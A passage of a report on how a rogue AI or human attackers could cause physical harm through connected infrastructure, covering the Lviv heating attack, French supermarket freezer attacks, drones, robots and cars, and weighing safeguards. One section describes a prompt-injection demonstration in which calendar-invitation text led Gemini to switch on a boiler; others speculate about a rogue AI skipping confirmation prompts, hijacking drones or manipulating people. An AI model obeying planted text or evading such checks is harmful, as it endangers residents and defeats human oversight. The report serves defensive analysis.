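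An attacker could conceivably cause harm indirectly if gas returned to a home where a burner's tap was still open. Someone in the home would have to turn the gas back on, and the burner would have to lack a working cut-off. Even then, somebody might smell the gas and open a window. Under the five conditions, this route requires the failure of several safeguards that aren't connected to any network, so it would be hard to cause in one home, let alone thousands. Meters elsewhere can follow different rules, so this conclusion may not apply in every country.

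A more realistic danger is that an attacker closes many valves at once in cold weather. Suppose 50,000 homes lose gas this way. After the supplier regains control, 4 per cent of households can't restart their own supply because they are confused, ill or away. If 40 technicians each visit 10 of these 2,000 homes a day, the last home waits five days. These numbers are invented, but the Merrimack Valley accident shows how much work a mass restart can involve. Most customers there didn't have gas again until 16 December, three months after the accident, and about 2,300 families moved into temporary housing, though the repairs were far more extensive than a reset.

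### The attack on heating in Lviv

Many Ukrainian cities have district heating, in which central plants heat water and pump it through underground pipes to apartment buildings. Equipment at a local heating point transfers the heat to the building's radiators and taps, and small controllers adjust it.

On the night of 22 to 23 January 2024, an attack on the utility Lvivteploenergo shut down 324 heating points in Sykhiv, a district of Lviv with about 100,000 residents. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reported the next day that 175 of them were running again and that the company expected to restore the rest by 9 p.m. In Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, the mayor said that heating was back but only 30 per cent of the hot water supply had been restored.

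Later accounts described a longer outage and disagreed about its size. Dragos, the industrial security company, wrote that the utility's facility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that the incident took almost two days to fix in sub-zero weather. Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) reported this as a loss of heat in all 600 buildings for nearly two days. Ukraine's security service instead gave the figure as "more than 600 households", according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*.

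The figure of 600 households is probably too low, because it would mean only about two apartments for each of the 324 heating points in a district of large apartment blocks. The two-day figure may be correct for the whole repair, since engineers often have to clean and check systems after the radiators are warm again. The same-day reports are better evidence of when most people got their heating back. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

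As far as anyone knows, the attackers were people. Dragos did not name a group, though The Record reports connections to the utility's network from internet addresses in Moscow before the attack. The attackers sent commands that made the heating controllers take inaccurate measurements and malfunction. Dragos concluded that equipment exposed to the internet had made the attack easier, as it did in the attacks on American waterworks two years later. Dragos discovered the malicious software in April, about three months after the heating failed.

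### How long a home stays warm

A building full of warm walls cools slowly, so the response window for lost heating is much longer than the one for excess gas pressure. A simple model gives the indoor temperature after t hours without heating:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + (starting temperature − outdoor temperature) × e^(−t/τ)

The building's time constant, τ, is the number of hours it takes for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. Thick walls and good insulation make it larger. For a hypothetical apartment that starts at 20 °C and has a time constant of 50 hours, the model gives these temperatures.

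| Outdoors | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C |
| −20 °C | 11 °C | 5 °C | −5 °C |

If the heating in Sykhiv returned within a day, a healthy adult in such an apartment would have been cold but probably unhurt. A baby or a frail older person could be in danger much sooner, so the time available to restore heating safely varies among residents of the same district. In the coldest case, water in the pipes would freeze before the end of the second day, and burst pipes can keep the heating off long after engineers have repaired the controls.

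The bombing of Kyiv in January 2026 shows how much worse a long outage can be. Russian air strikes left more than 4,000 apartment buildings without heating and more than 1 million people without electricity for days, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Cold war* (2026). The mayor estimated that 600,000 people had left the city that month. DW reported temperatures below −20 °C and described a resident carrying pots of boiling water into her bedroom in an apartment block that had been without heating for two weeks. A cyberattack like the one in Lviv leaves most of the pipes and boilers intact, so engineers can usually restore heating much sooner than they can rebuild a bombed plant.

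The danger of losing gas depends heavily on whether homes still have electricity. If they do, people can use electric heaters, although thousands of them running at once may overload the local supply. Most gas boilers also stop in a power cut, so the harm from cold overlaps with deaths in power cuts. An attacker who shut down both gas and electricity at once would do much more than twice the damage of shutting down one.

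As at waterworks, staff who have practised running the system by hand can shorten an outage, and taking controllers off the internet makes one less likely. Cities can open heated public rooms, as Kyiv did with tents where people warmed themselves and charged their devices. The rooms help most if the city already has a list of residents who will need transport to reach them. People who stay at home sometimes burn fuel indoors to keep warm, and the carbon monoxide can kill them even when the cold would not. A battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm still works if the electricity is out.

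## Connected homes and buildings

Heaters, ovens and freezers can start fires, and many now accept commands over the internet. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers overheated refrigeration equipment at about 700 French food shops, and at least 15 fires broke out. The French authorities have mentioned no injuries and blame human hackers. Homes and buildings have many safeguards that work without a network, but the fires suggest that some of the shops lacked one they needed.

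### How commands reach a device

A connected thermostat usually keeps a link open to its maker's servers. When the owner turns up the heating in a phone app, the app sends the request to those servers, which check the account and pass the command to the thermostat. The owner can therefore warm the house from another country. Many connected locks and ovens work similarly. An intruder who took over a maker's servers could send commands to every home they serve without breaking into any home network.

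Offices and apartment blocks often have a building management system, which resembles SCADA and controls heating, ventilation and door locks from one screen. A lift's remote link often only reports faults, and a controller in the building moves the car. Some newer systems let outside software call the lift to a floor.

One control panel typically runs all the fridges and freezers in a supermarket, and maintenance companies can adjust it from anywhere, according to HotNews.ro's *Noaptea în care frigiderele supermarketurilor din Franța s-au încălzit*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, says in Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* that such systems let a chain watch temperatures across hundreds of stores, save energy and repair many faults without sending a technician. But central management also creates single points of failure, says Kevin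 Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

Even if 700 shops don't share a platform, a method that works on one will probably work on the rest if they have similar controllers that can be reached from the internet. The French attack seems to have happened this way. The Paris prosecutor's statement, quoted in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés*, describes attackers taking over the shops' controllers remotely and mentions no break-in at a manufacturer's central servers. However, one chain, E.Leclerc, at first described an attack on one of its refrigeration suppliers.

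### The attack on French supermarkets

Ice builds up on the cold coils inside a freezer. To melt it, the controller regularly stops the cooling and, in many designs, switches on an electric heater. Defrosting normally takes about two hours a day, according to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026). The attackers kept the equipment defrosting. As in the hypothetical food factory, the same intrusion also let them disable the alarms that should have sounded as the temperature rose.

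The published counts of affected shops differ, mainly because the early ones were incomplete. Tahiti Infos' *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (2026) gave the chains' own figures on the first day: at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, just under 100 in the Coopérative U group, 80 Carrefour supermarkets and about 30 Monoprix shops. These add up to roughly 500, which was also the first national estimate, but they leave out E.Leclerc, which said only that "several" of its shops were affected. Four weeks later, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report, put the total at about 700 retail sites and mentioned other victims in the food industry, including small butchers and a slaughterhouse.

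CERT-FR counts at least 15 fires and the prosecutor about 20, so between one site in 47 and one in 35 had a fire. Both use the French term *départs de feu*, which includes small fires and doesn't imply that whole buildings burned. Neither explains why most of the shops had no fire.

Intermarché's owner said that fridges in about 150 of its shops had warmed to 50 °C for six hours, while Gulf News' *French retailers forced to discard fresh, frozen food after refrigeration systems hacked* cites a report of 80 °C at one shop. Some figures in news reports may be temperature settings rather than measurements. Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026) makes this point about a Swedish shop that attackers targeted in November, noting that a changed setting there did not show how warm the food became.

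The best account of a single shop comes from Charles Dezon, who manages an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux. He told Le Monde that the attack had probably begun at about 11 p.m., but that nobody at the shop knew until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. No alarm had alerted the staff. The sprinklers had gone off because the cold room had reached 50 °C, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. A sprinkler head usually opens when heat breaks a small glass bulb, so someone who hacks the refrigeration controls can't switch it off.

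Five hours is far too long if people are sleeping in the same building. Smoke can make a room deadly within minutes, so residents of a flat above a shop would have to rely on smoke alarms rather than on someone noticing that the freezers were warm.

### Injuries, suspects and the role of AI

Neither CERT-FR nor the prosecutor mentions anyone being hurt. One of the offences under investigation is damage by a means dangerous to people, but that doesn't imply an injury. The timing probably helped, because few people are in a supermarket on a Sunday night. Spoiled food could have made customers ill, but Intermarché said it had thrown away everything affected.

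On 9 November, the French authorities attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. US agencies treat this unit and CyberAv3ngers as the same group, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers of the attacks on Minnesota's waterworks. CERT-FR bases its attribution on several clues. The attackers left traces of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack within a day or so. The servers used in the attack had also probed other industrial equipment in ways typical of the unit.

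The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leader and his two deputies and requested international arrest warrants. Iran calls the accusations "baseless", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). No court has tested the evidence, and Clubic cautions that attackers can disguise their internet addresses. Still, the public case against Iran is more detailed in this attack than in the Minnesota one.

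A second wave began on the night of 1 November and reached at least 11 European countries. The victims included British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service. The attacks on the blood service could make this wave more serious for patients, although Martin reports no harm to them. The French attribution doesn't cover the second wave, and early reports didn't establish whether the two waves were connected, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*.

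None of these accounts reports that AI played any part in either wave. CERT-FR says that Shahid Kaveh has had its own scripts for controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024. Tellier thought the October attack was so simple that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". AI models could probably do it too, because those that took over a robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory had a harder task. A rogue AI could also attack many sites at once without recruiting anyone.

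Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe* reports that the security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. If an attacker overheated all of them and they caught fire as often as the French sites did, there would be about 280 to 370 fires. This estimate is rough because equipment differs and one shop may have several systems.

### An AI assistant that operated a home

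An AI assistant that runs household devices already has the owner's permission to control them, so it doesn't need to hack into them. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a stranger could exploit this access through Google's Gemini assistant, which could mistake the stranger's text, such as the wording of a calendar invitation, for instructions from its owner. In a demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment, Gemini switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on a boiler without the resident asking it to.

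Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, many of which involved messages or personal data. They rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. This figure reflects their judgements of likelihood and severity, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

The test is good evidence that text given to a language model can lead it to operate physical equipment. People wrote the instructions and Gemini had no aim of its own, so the test is not evidence of a rogue AI. It also did not come close to injuring anyone. An open shutter might help a burglar, and a boiler that starts at the wrong time still has its own safety cut-offs. The attack could reach only devices that the resident had linked to the assistant.

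The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google responded with filters for planted instructions, stricter handling of links and a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions. It told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the weakness. Nassi and colleagues estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

Confirmation is the most useful of these changes against a rogue AI, but only if separate software enforces it. If the assistant decides when to ask for confirmation, a rogue one could skip the request. A button on the oven would be safer still, because somebody would have to be in the kitchen to press it. Many ovens already require the owner to enable remote starting at the appliance before each use.

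### What keeps a malfunction from hurting someone

Most older safeguards in a building are mechanical, like the food factory's relief valve, and respond directly to heat, speed or a person's hand.

| Equipment | Danger | Safeguard that needs no network | Who is still at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, oven or freezer | Overheating and fire | Thermal cut-out | People asleep nearby, if the cut-out is missing or fails |
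| Electronic lock | Being trapped inside | Handle that releases the latch mechanically | Someone who can't reach or turn the handle |
| Lift | Falling or moving too fast | Spring-applied brake and a device that grips the rails | Someone stuck between floors who urgently needs a doctor |

A thermal cut-out is a switch that opens when it gets too hot. In a common design, a small disc made of two metals snaps into a different shape at a fixed temperature and breaks the circuit. The cut-out must interrupt the heater's power directly, because an intruder who has taken over the controller can ignore any signal the cut-out sends to it.

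The French fires suggest that some refrigeration equipment lacked a suitable cut-out or had one that failed, though the investigators haven't published a technical explanation. In Belgium, the refrigeration company Sabcobel found about 20 affected units in November among the hundreds of systems it manages. Its chief executive said the units needed physical modifications as well as software updates. He didn't describe the modifications, but some hardware changes can prevent overheating even when an attacker controls the software.

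Doors are less dangerous than they are in films. Fire codes generally require that people be able to leave without a working computer, and many electronic locks open from the inside with an ordinary handle. Magnetic locks on exit doors usually release when the power fails, which lets people out but may also let an intruder in. A walk-in cold room should have a release on the inside. But some front doors need a key on both sides, and a resident who can't find the key during a fire may be trapped whether or not the lock is connected.

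A lift's brake works similarly. Electric current holds it open against a spring, so it closes when the current stops. A separate mechanical governor stops the car if it moves too fast. An attacker could therefore strand people more easily than drop them. Most would be unharmed if the emergency telephone worked and someone came, but the delay could be dangerous for a patient.

Smoke alarms give people time to escape a fire. A battery-powered alarm will sound even if an attacker has disabled every other device in the home. Alarms that also send warnings to a phone are useful when the house is empty, as long as the siren doesn't depend on the internet connection.

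People in the building may also intervene. At a butcher's shop in Athens, employees starting work at 4 a.m. noticed that an attacker had changed the temperature. A technician needed two hours to regain control, and the meat was unharmed. Nobody was watching at an ICA shop in Stockholm when an attack began at about 2 a.m., and the shop lost its food. In a home, the likely victim may also be the only person who can unplug the device, so the safety of a device that can burn someone shouldn't depend on that person being awake.

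### Product security law

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have covered consumer products that can connect to the internet. Makers may not give every unit the same default password. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

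These rules would help with a cheap camera or a connected heater, but they set no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. The law also excludes business equipment that no consumer buys, such as a supermarket's refrigeration controller.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter and covers both consumer and business products. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to design most connected products securely and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

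The reporting duty took effect a month before the French attack and covers products already on the market as well as new ones. The duty to fix vulnerabilities applies to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. An unmodified refrigeration controller from 2015 can therefore stay in use without its maker having to fix its vulnerabilities.

### Equipment without updates

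Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers in the October attack, said most of the affected units were old products that no longer received software or security updates, and that it had long advised customers to replace them. The American manufacturer Copeland found a vulnerability in controllers it had discontinued. According to ITPro, researchers had reported flaws in a Danfoss system two months before the attack, and the company's fix appears not to have covered an older version that it no longer supported. As of October, investigators had not confirmed which weakness the attackers used.

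Makers can't reasonably update every product forever, but owners have little reason to throw out equipment that still keeps food cold. Even an available update can take a long time to install. Tellier says technicians have to visit some refrigeration systems and plug a USB stick into each device. If a chain had 300 shops and its technicians could visit four each working day, the last shop would stay vulnerable for about 15 weeks.

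Disconnecting the equipment is much quicker, and a freezer doesn't need the internet to stay cold. Businesses in Athens switched off the Wi-Fi to their refrigeration units, and Sabcobel's technicians worked through the night to disconnect affected units from the network. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos advises retailers to list their refrigeration systems, check whether the makers still support them, and secure any remote access that remains.

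A shop that takes its freezers offline also loses the alerts that warn a remote technician of an ordinary breakdown. The owner can replace those alerts with a separate thermometer that sends temperature warnings but cannot control the freezer. In Gradignan, such a thermometer might have woken the manager hours before the delivery driver arrived.

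## Drones and robots

A drone or mobile robot can travel to a person, whereas a hacked freezer can hurt only people near it. An attacker therefore relies less on luck to meet the fourth condition, that a person is exposed, and the machine can arrive too quickly for anyone to react. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine. People had armed it, launched it and picked the place, but its onboard software had apparently chosen the exact target.

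### Taking over civilian drones

To hijack a civilian drone, an AI would have to get into the radio link, the pilot's phone or the maker's servers, depending on the drone model. The drone would also have to be ready to fly. Most consumer drones are usually switched off in a case, and a person has to charge the battery and set the drone down outdoors. It can then fly for perhaps half an hour. If the average drone flew for two hours a month, only about 2,700 of every million would be in the air at any moment.

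Drone fleets that use docking stations are more vulnerable. Some police forces and companies keep drones in docks that charge and launch them with nobody nearby, so the only person overseeing them may be a supervisor in a distant control room. A single hack could also give access to the whole fleet.

An unarmed drone can injure someone by hitting them or by getting in the way of an aircraft. In January 2025, a man flew a consumer drone into a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, tearing a hole in its wing. Nobody was hurt, but the plane was out of service for several days during the wildfires. Vermeer and colleagues worry more about large drones, which could do great damage just by crashing into a crowd. Their RAND paper lists a rogue AI among the possible hijackers of robots.

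### Taking over military drones

Armed forces encrypt the links to their drones and try to keep the control stations off public networks. An outside attacker would have to defeat those protections and would still depend on the ground crew to fuel and arm the aircraft. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact American surveillance drone and claimed to have taken control of it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. There is no well-documented public case of an outsider taking over an armed military drone and attacking people with it.

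If the armed forces had already connected an AI to their weapons, it would not need to break in, as in Nakasone's scenario of an escaped hacking agent. Officers would still decide which drones to arm and when to launch them, but the weapon's design would determine whether anyone approved each strike.

### Persuading people to supply armed drones

An AI without access to a drone could try to get people to provide armed ones by paying, persuading or deceiving them. It would depend on these people at every step, and any of them could refuse, make a mistake or call the police. AI agents have already tried to manipulate strangers, as in the AISI exercise, but most people would be far more suspicious of a request to handle weapons than of a request to accept code.

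A rogue AI would need fewer steps to injure people if criminals already owned weapons that choose their own targets. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A gang's use of these weapons would be human misuse, not a rogue AI attack, unless an AI system was pursuing its own aim through the gang.

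### Autonomous targeting in war

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement once a person has activated it, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone fits this definition if people choose only an area and the software picks a target there. Many armed drones don't fit it, because a pilot either steers them all the way or marks a target and lets software steer the final stretch.

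Unmanned machines are now common in Ukraine, but people still control most of them. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes an operation without infantry and reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. It also cites a report by CSIS, an American think tank, that found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. In a comparable operation in December 2024, soldiers steered the ground robots by remote control. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million it produced.

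Much of that evidence dates from 2024, and later reports describe more autonomy. A weapons expert quoted in Teslova's (2026) *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* said that by May 2026 Ukraine could launch drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directed them onto Russian military targets. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has also described tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, he said that it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. His claim about civilians needs independent confirmation, since Ukraine is a party to the war.

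The strike that killed the three civilians happened on 6 July beside a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers and specialists who had examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the filling station and that its software had chosen the exact target once it arrived. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building instead.

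Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that specialists found no antennas for remote control. That alone would not prove autonomy, because a drone can also follow a programmed route. The stronger evidence was computer code that, in their view, showed that the makers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is accurate for the last moments of the flight, but people chose the filling station.

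Military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software in such drones compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator does. Another expert quoted there expects human operators to remain for years, partly because an error on a long flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or its own side. Such a drone has no aims of its own, so the strike in Zaporizhzhia is not an example of a rogue AI. However, a rogue AI that gained control of such drones would not need a person to approve each strike.

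Militaries have a strong reason to keep building autonomous drones because jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, and software that finishes the mission alone doesn't need that link. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that this incentive will remove humans from targeting decisions completely.

International rules are years away. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention does not decide by vote, so any member can block a decision (The News International,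 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that target people. A treaty could reduce the number of weapons that can kill without a person's approval, although it would not bind an AI.

### The UN report on Libya

Popular accounts often date the first killing by an autonomous weapon to Libya in 2020. They rely on a few sentences from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel wrote that forces allied with the UN-recognised government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and attacked them with remotely piloted aircraft "or" with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection.

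KPBS (2021) pointed out that the panel did not state that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The panel also did not establish which weapon hit which target, or whether the Kargu-2, which a person can also fly manually, was choosing its own targets. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds that remnants of one Kargu-2 were found in Libya, but that it was unclear who had deployed it.

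*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints an analysis from The Verge in which two experts disagree. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used AI to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that outsiders did not know how the forces had used the drones, and that missiles and howitzers were also firing in the battle.

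The Verge also took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the panel's report, the phrase directly follows a mention of air-defence systems and most naturally refers to those, so it is poor evidence that anyone died.

Kallenborn notes that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether software or a person is choosing the target. Witnesses on the ground therefore can't tell which one chose it, and investigators need the drone's code or records, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. They would face the same difficulty if a rogue AI had given the orders.

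### RAND's warning about robots

Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could someday put millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, under the control of a hostile AI. The worst cases assume that someone has built AGI and that the robots are mobile, have skilled hands and carry enough computing power to run it.

The paper presents most robots as less worrying. It argues that their benefits probably outweigh their risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people apply them properly. But robot owners may well fail to do so, since they may be no more careful than the owners of the hacked waterworks and freezers.

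Newer AI models make it easier for one kind of software to operate many kinds of machine. *Embodied AI* (2025) describes models that use camera images and written instructions to choose a robot's next movement, much as a language model chooses the next word. It points out that a robot can cause immediate physical damage more easily than an AI that exists only on a computer.

Cutting a robot's network connection stops new commands from an AI on a distant server, but if the hostile model runs inside the robot, someone has to cut the power. Vermeer and colleagues therefore suggest giving each robot only the computing power, speed and moving parts that its job requires. They point out that a hacked humanoid could do much more harm than a hacked vacuum cleaner.

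In 2024, hackers drove robot vacuums around homes in several American cities and shouted abuse through the speakers, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Humanoid robots may be no better protected. Fierce Network's *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat* reports that researchers found a way to take over a model already used by laboratories, universities and police forces, and that one compromised robot could infect others nearby. Both findings came from research rather than actual attacks.

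### What today's robots can do

The strongest robots are the least mobile. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Some can lift hundreds of kilograms, but most are bolted to the floor, often behind a fence.

Humanoids can walk up to people, but there are far fewer of them. Market researchers' estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 ranged from roughly 10,000 to 20,000, and the number has probably grown since. Small models can lift only a few kilograms with one arm, and larger ones can lift 20 kg or more. A battery commonly lasts two to five hours, and some robots can recharge or change it without help.

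These limits would hamper a robot uprising far more than a single injury, which takes only a few seconds of battery life. An industrial robot's ordinary strength can be enough to kill someone. In November 2023, one running no hostile software crushed a technician to death while he was inspecting it at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant. South Korean media reported that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

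### Why warning may last only seconds

The time available to respond to a moving machine is roughly its distance from the nearest person divided by its speed. The figures below are invented and are for a machine heading straight for someone.

| Machine | Distance | Speed | Time until contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone far away | 4.8 km | 20 metres per second | 4 minutes |
| Drone nearby | 200 m | 20 metres per second | 10 seconds |
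| Walking robot | 3 m | 1.5 metres per second | 2 seconds |
| Robot arm | 0.5 m | 1 metre per second | half a second |

A network of microphones in Ukraine can detect a drone up to 4.8 km away and report it within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. Sound takes another 14 seconds to travel that far, so the report could take up to 26 seconds. People near the distant drone's target would then have about three and a half minutes to take cover, but the nearby drone could hit two seconds before the report.

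Few cities at peace have a network like this, and even one that detected a hijacked delivery drone might not recognise the attack, because the drone would look normal until it left its route. The supervisor would then have to suspect that the screen was wrong, check it and act, which took the operator in the hypothetical food factory several minutes. Even an alert person with a stop button within reach would probably be too late to stop the walking robot or the arm.

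Because people can't react this quickly, most of the protection has to be in place before the machine moves. Slowing the machine down is one of the simplest measures. Factories commonly limit a robot arm to 0.25 metres per second while a technician works beside it. At that speed, the arm in the table would take two seconds to reach the person instead of half a second. It would also strike with one-sixteenth of the energy, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed. But the limit has to be built into the motor or a separate safety controller. If it is only a setting in the main software, a hostile update could remove it.

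### Defences against drones

Most countries restrict how high drones may fly and keep them away from airports, but these rules would not restrain a rogue AI. Geofencing, in which software stops a drone from entering a forbidden area, offers more protection. However, in January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced most of its automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore. Vermeer and colleagues propose fitting drones with receivers for keep-away signals broadcast by sites such as oil refineries. Like a speed limit, the receiver would work best on hardware that an intruder in the flight software couldn't change.

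American and European rules also require many drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. This remote identification helps police find a careless pilot, but it does not stop the drone, and after a hijacking it would lead police to an innocent owner.

Depending on the country, authorised agencies may stop a drone in flight by jamming its radio link, catching it in a net or shooting it down. Jamming does little against a drone that no longer needs the link, and a disabled drone can still hurt people if it falls on a crowd. Trained crews and equipment are expensive, so they can protect a stadium or an airport but not every street.

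### Stop buttons and signed updates

A good emergency stop button cuts power to a robot's motors directly, so the robot's main software can't override it. Factories often also have a switch on the fence gate that stops the robot before anyone comes within reach. The switch is the better safeguard because nobody has to notice a malfunction first.

Cutting the power isn't always safe, because a humanoid may fall on the person it was threatening and a flying drone will drop. As with the water pumps, the least dangerous state depends on the machine. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a failing robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and finally go somewhere safe to wait for repair. This would work well for an ordinary fault, but a hijacked robot would follow the sequence only if a separate controller enforced it.

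Signed updates address RAND's main fear. The maker digitally signs each update with a secret key, and the robot refuses any update whose signature does not match, so an intruder who controls only the network can't install false software. The check fails if the intruder obtains the key or adds malicious code to an update before the maker signs it, because every robot would accept that update as genuine. Makers can reduce this danger by keeping the key offline and requiring several people to approve each release.

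Vermeer and colleagues would also allow updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. That would prevent a robot from changing its behaviour halfway through lifting a patient. It would not stop a bad update that the maker had signed, so makers also need to release updates in stages. If a company with a million robots sent each update to 1 per cent of them and waited a week before updating the rest, a dangerous fault that appeared during that week would affect 10,000 robots instead of a million. A fault that appeared later could still reach them all, so a robot that works beside people also needs a speed limit that no update can change.

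## Road vehicles

An attacker who took over a moving car's brakes could immediately endanger the people inside. In 2015, researchers disabled a car's engine and brakes from miles away. There is still no well-documented public case of a remote vehicle hack injuring anyone. The closest thing to a fleet-wide attack was a malfunction in March 2026 that stopped more than 100 driverless taxis in traffic in Wuhan, China.

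### What a network can reach in a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. Some run the entertainment screen and the link to the owner's phone app, and communicate with the outside world through a mobile modem, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Others control the motor, gearbox, brakes and steering. The two groups have to exchange some data, for example so that the app can start the engine, but a gateway between them should let through only the messages each side needs. Motor1's *Can Someone Really Hack Your Car?* notes that how well the two groups are isolated varies by make, model and year.

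Driver assistance has made the gateway more important. Most cars from 1990 had no electric motor attached to the steering, so no computer could steer them. Lane-keeping assistance needs such a motor, and a false command might be able to use it.

A driver can usually stop a car that speeds up by itself, because in most cars the brake pedal pushes fluid to the wheels and the brakes are stronger than the engine. Some newer designs send the pedal's signal electronically and rely on backup circuits. These backups work well against a broken wire, but they help less against an intruder if all the circuits run the same software.

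Car software vulnerabilities are increasingly found outside the car itself. CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg of 413 software vulnerabilities that the industry reported between 2022 and 2024. A decade earlier, the flaws were concentrated in the vehicles' own control systems. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud servers has since nearly tripled. A server flaw gives less direct access to the brakes, but one server may be connected to every car a manufacturer has sold.

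### The Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* reporter was driving it. According to Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, the reporter had agreed to the test and the researchers were miles away. On a motorway, they disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl with traffic coming up behind. They disabled the brakes only later, at low speed in an empty car park, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. At the time, they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

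The demonstration showed that an intruder could reach the equipment that moves a car through its entertainment system. It did not show that anyone could steer a Jeep at full speed, although some retellings imply that it did. Losing power on a motorway is still dangerous. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 46 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react, so nobody outside the car could help in time.

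Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US with similar equipment. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had no crashes or injuries on file, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). The company said there had been no unauthorised remote hacks of its vehicles in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

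### What researchers have reached since

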